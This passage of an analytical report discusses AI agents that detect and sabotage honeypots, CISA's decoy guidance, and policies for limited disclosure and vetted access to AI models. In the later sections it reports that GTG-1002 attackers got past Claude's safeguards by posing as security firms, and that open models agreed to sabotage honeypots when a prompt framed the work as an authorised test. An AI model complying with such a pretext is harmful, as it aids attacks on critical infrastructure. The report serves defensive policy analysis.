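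The researchers reported no fix for Conpot. They describe it as more of a reference project than an actively released product, and they opened a public report on its code page to alert other users to the problem. GasPot's developers may have nothing to fix, since its lack of protection is deliberate. Adding a password check would stop the sabotage but make the decoy less realistic.

Cordeiro and colleagues also released their code, all their prompts and the records of every run. Other researchers can use these to check the results and test their own honeypots. The release also gives attackers the fingerprints, the explanations that made the agents much better at recognising decoys, and working sabotage programs. The paper discourages misuse but doesn't explain why the benefits of releasing everything outweigh the risks. The fingerprints were mostly public already, so the case for withholding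 is strongest for the sabotage programs for Conpot and GasPot, which still worked.

Governments have mostly chosen to publish methods. On 16 September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) describes the guide as the agency's first on deploying decoys. The 22-page guide is mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, especially those with little money or staff. It grew out of discussions with CISA's own threat hunters and penetration testers.

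CISA's guide groups decoy operations under three goals: exposing intruders, disrupting them, and drawing them into a controlled environment to study them. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) explains that CISA treats the third as a later step because it requires isolated systems and skilled staff who can manage the legal risks. CISA recommends starting with simpler measures, such as fake administrator credentials, and monitoring them with software the organisation already owns. It also warns that a decoy must not give an intruder a way into real systems.

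Publishing this advice carries little risk because it doesn't tell an intruder which files at a particular water company are fake. The examples, such as a fake spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx", are a possible exception. If hundreds of organisations copied that name, an attacker could add it to a list of files to avoid.

Testing would help catch such mistakes. The guide recommends using red teams to test and refine decoys, according to *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026). In a thorough test, the red team would have the guide, the decoy software and every published fingerprint, and would try to tell the decoys from real systems.

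It is less clear that small organisations will maintain their decoys. Starks quotes a CISA official who says the guide is for defensive teams "regardless of skill level", but a Sysdig researcher told ITPro that deception best suits organisations with mature security programmes. The British pilot also found that badly configured tools could miss threats or even let attackers in. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys, so decoys compete for attention with compulsory measures. If the guidance led many small teams to install honeypots and forget them, a smaller share of operators would install fixes, and publishing a fingerprint would do more harm. Honeytokens need less maintenance, which is another reason to start with them.

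### Delayed and limited sharing

Defenders who want neither full publication nor secrecy can delay what they publish or share it with fewer people. Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) proposes that organisations disclose the attacks they detect, partly to deter other attackers. They would keep a random 20 to 50% of attacks secret and publish the rest after cleanup and a random delay, so that intruders don't learn exactly what the defence can see.

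If an organisation randomly withholds reports of some attacks it detects, an intruder who reads nothing about an attack cannot conclude that it went unnoticed. Repeated attacks weaken this protection. If the organisation withholds half the attacks it detects, the chance that it withholds all of three independent attempts is only 12.5%. Random withholding therefore works better for a company that reports a few major incidents than for a sensor network that an attacker can test every day, as the mapping attacks on public sensor reports showed.

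Mittelsteadt and colleagues favour wider sharing within a restricted group. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI companies, cloud providers and other operators would pool signs of attacks by AI agents. They argue that an attacker can spread the steps of an operation across several models and platforms, so no single company may see enough to recognise it. The exchange does not yet exist, and it would have to keep attackers from joining or stealing a member's access.

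There is some evidence that limited disclosure slows attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that researchers disclosed fully with attacks on flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported. These were ordinary software flaws, so the effect may differ in size for decoys, but the result is evidence against the claim that attackers always know already what defenders might disclose.

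### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies restrict their most capable cyber models for similar reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. OpenAI's Daybreak is another vetted-access programme for cyber-capable models. These restrictions are meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

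The head start may be short. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If other developers kept to that trend, they would reach the same level in about seven months, though this could be off by several months. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. Within months, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that this was futile, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Recreating a frontier model today would cost too much for two students, but not for a rival company.

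Vetting has an advantage over safeguards that depend on what users say about themselves. The operators behind GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Cordeiro and colleagues report that their three open models refused isolated, openly offensive requests but usually agreed to sabotage honeypots when the prompt described an authorised test. A company that checks a user's identity doesn't have to rely on such a claim, although an intruder who stole an approved user's login might get the same access.

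However, restricting frontier models would do little to protect decoys. Rouxii's agents ran on modestly sized models that anyone can download. An attacker who wants to repeat their results needs the fingerprints more than a better model.
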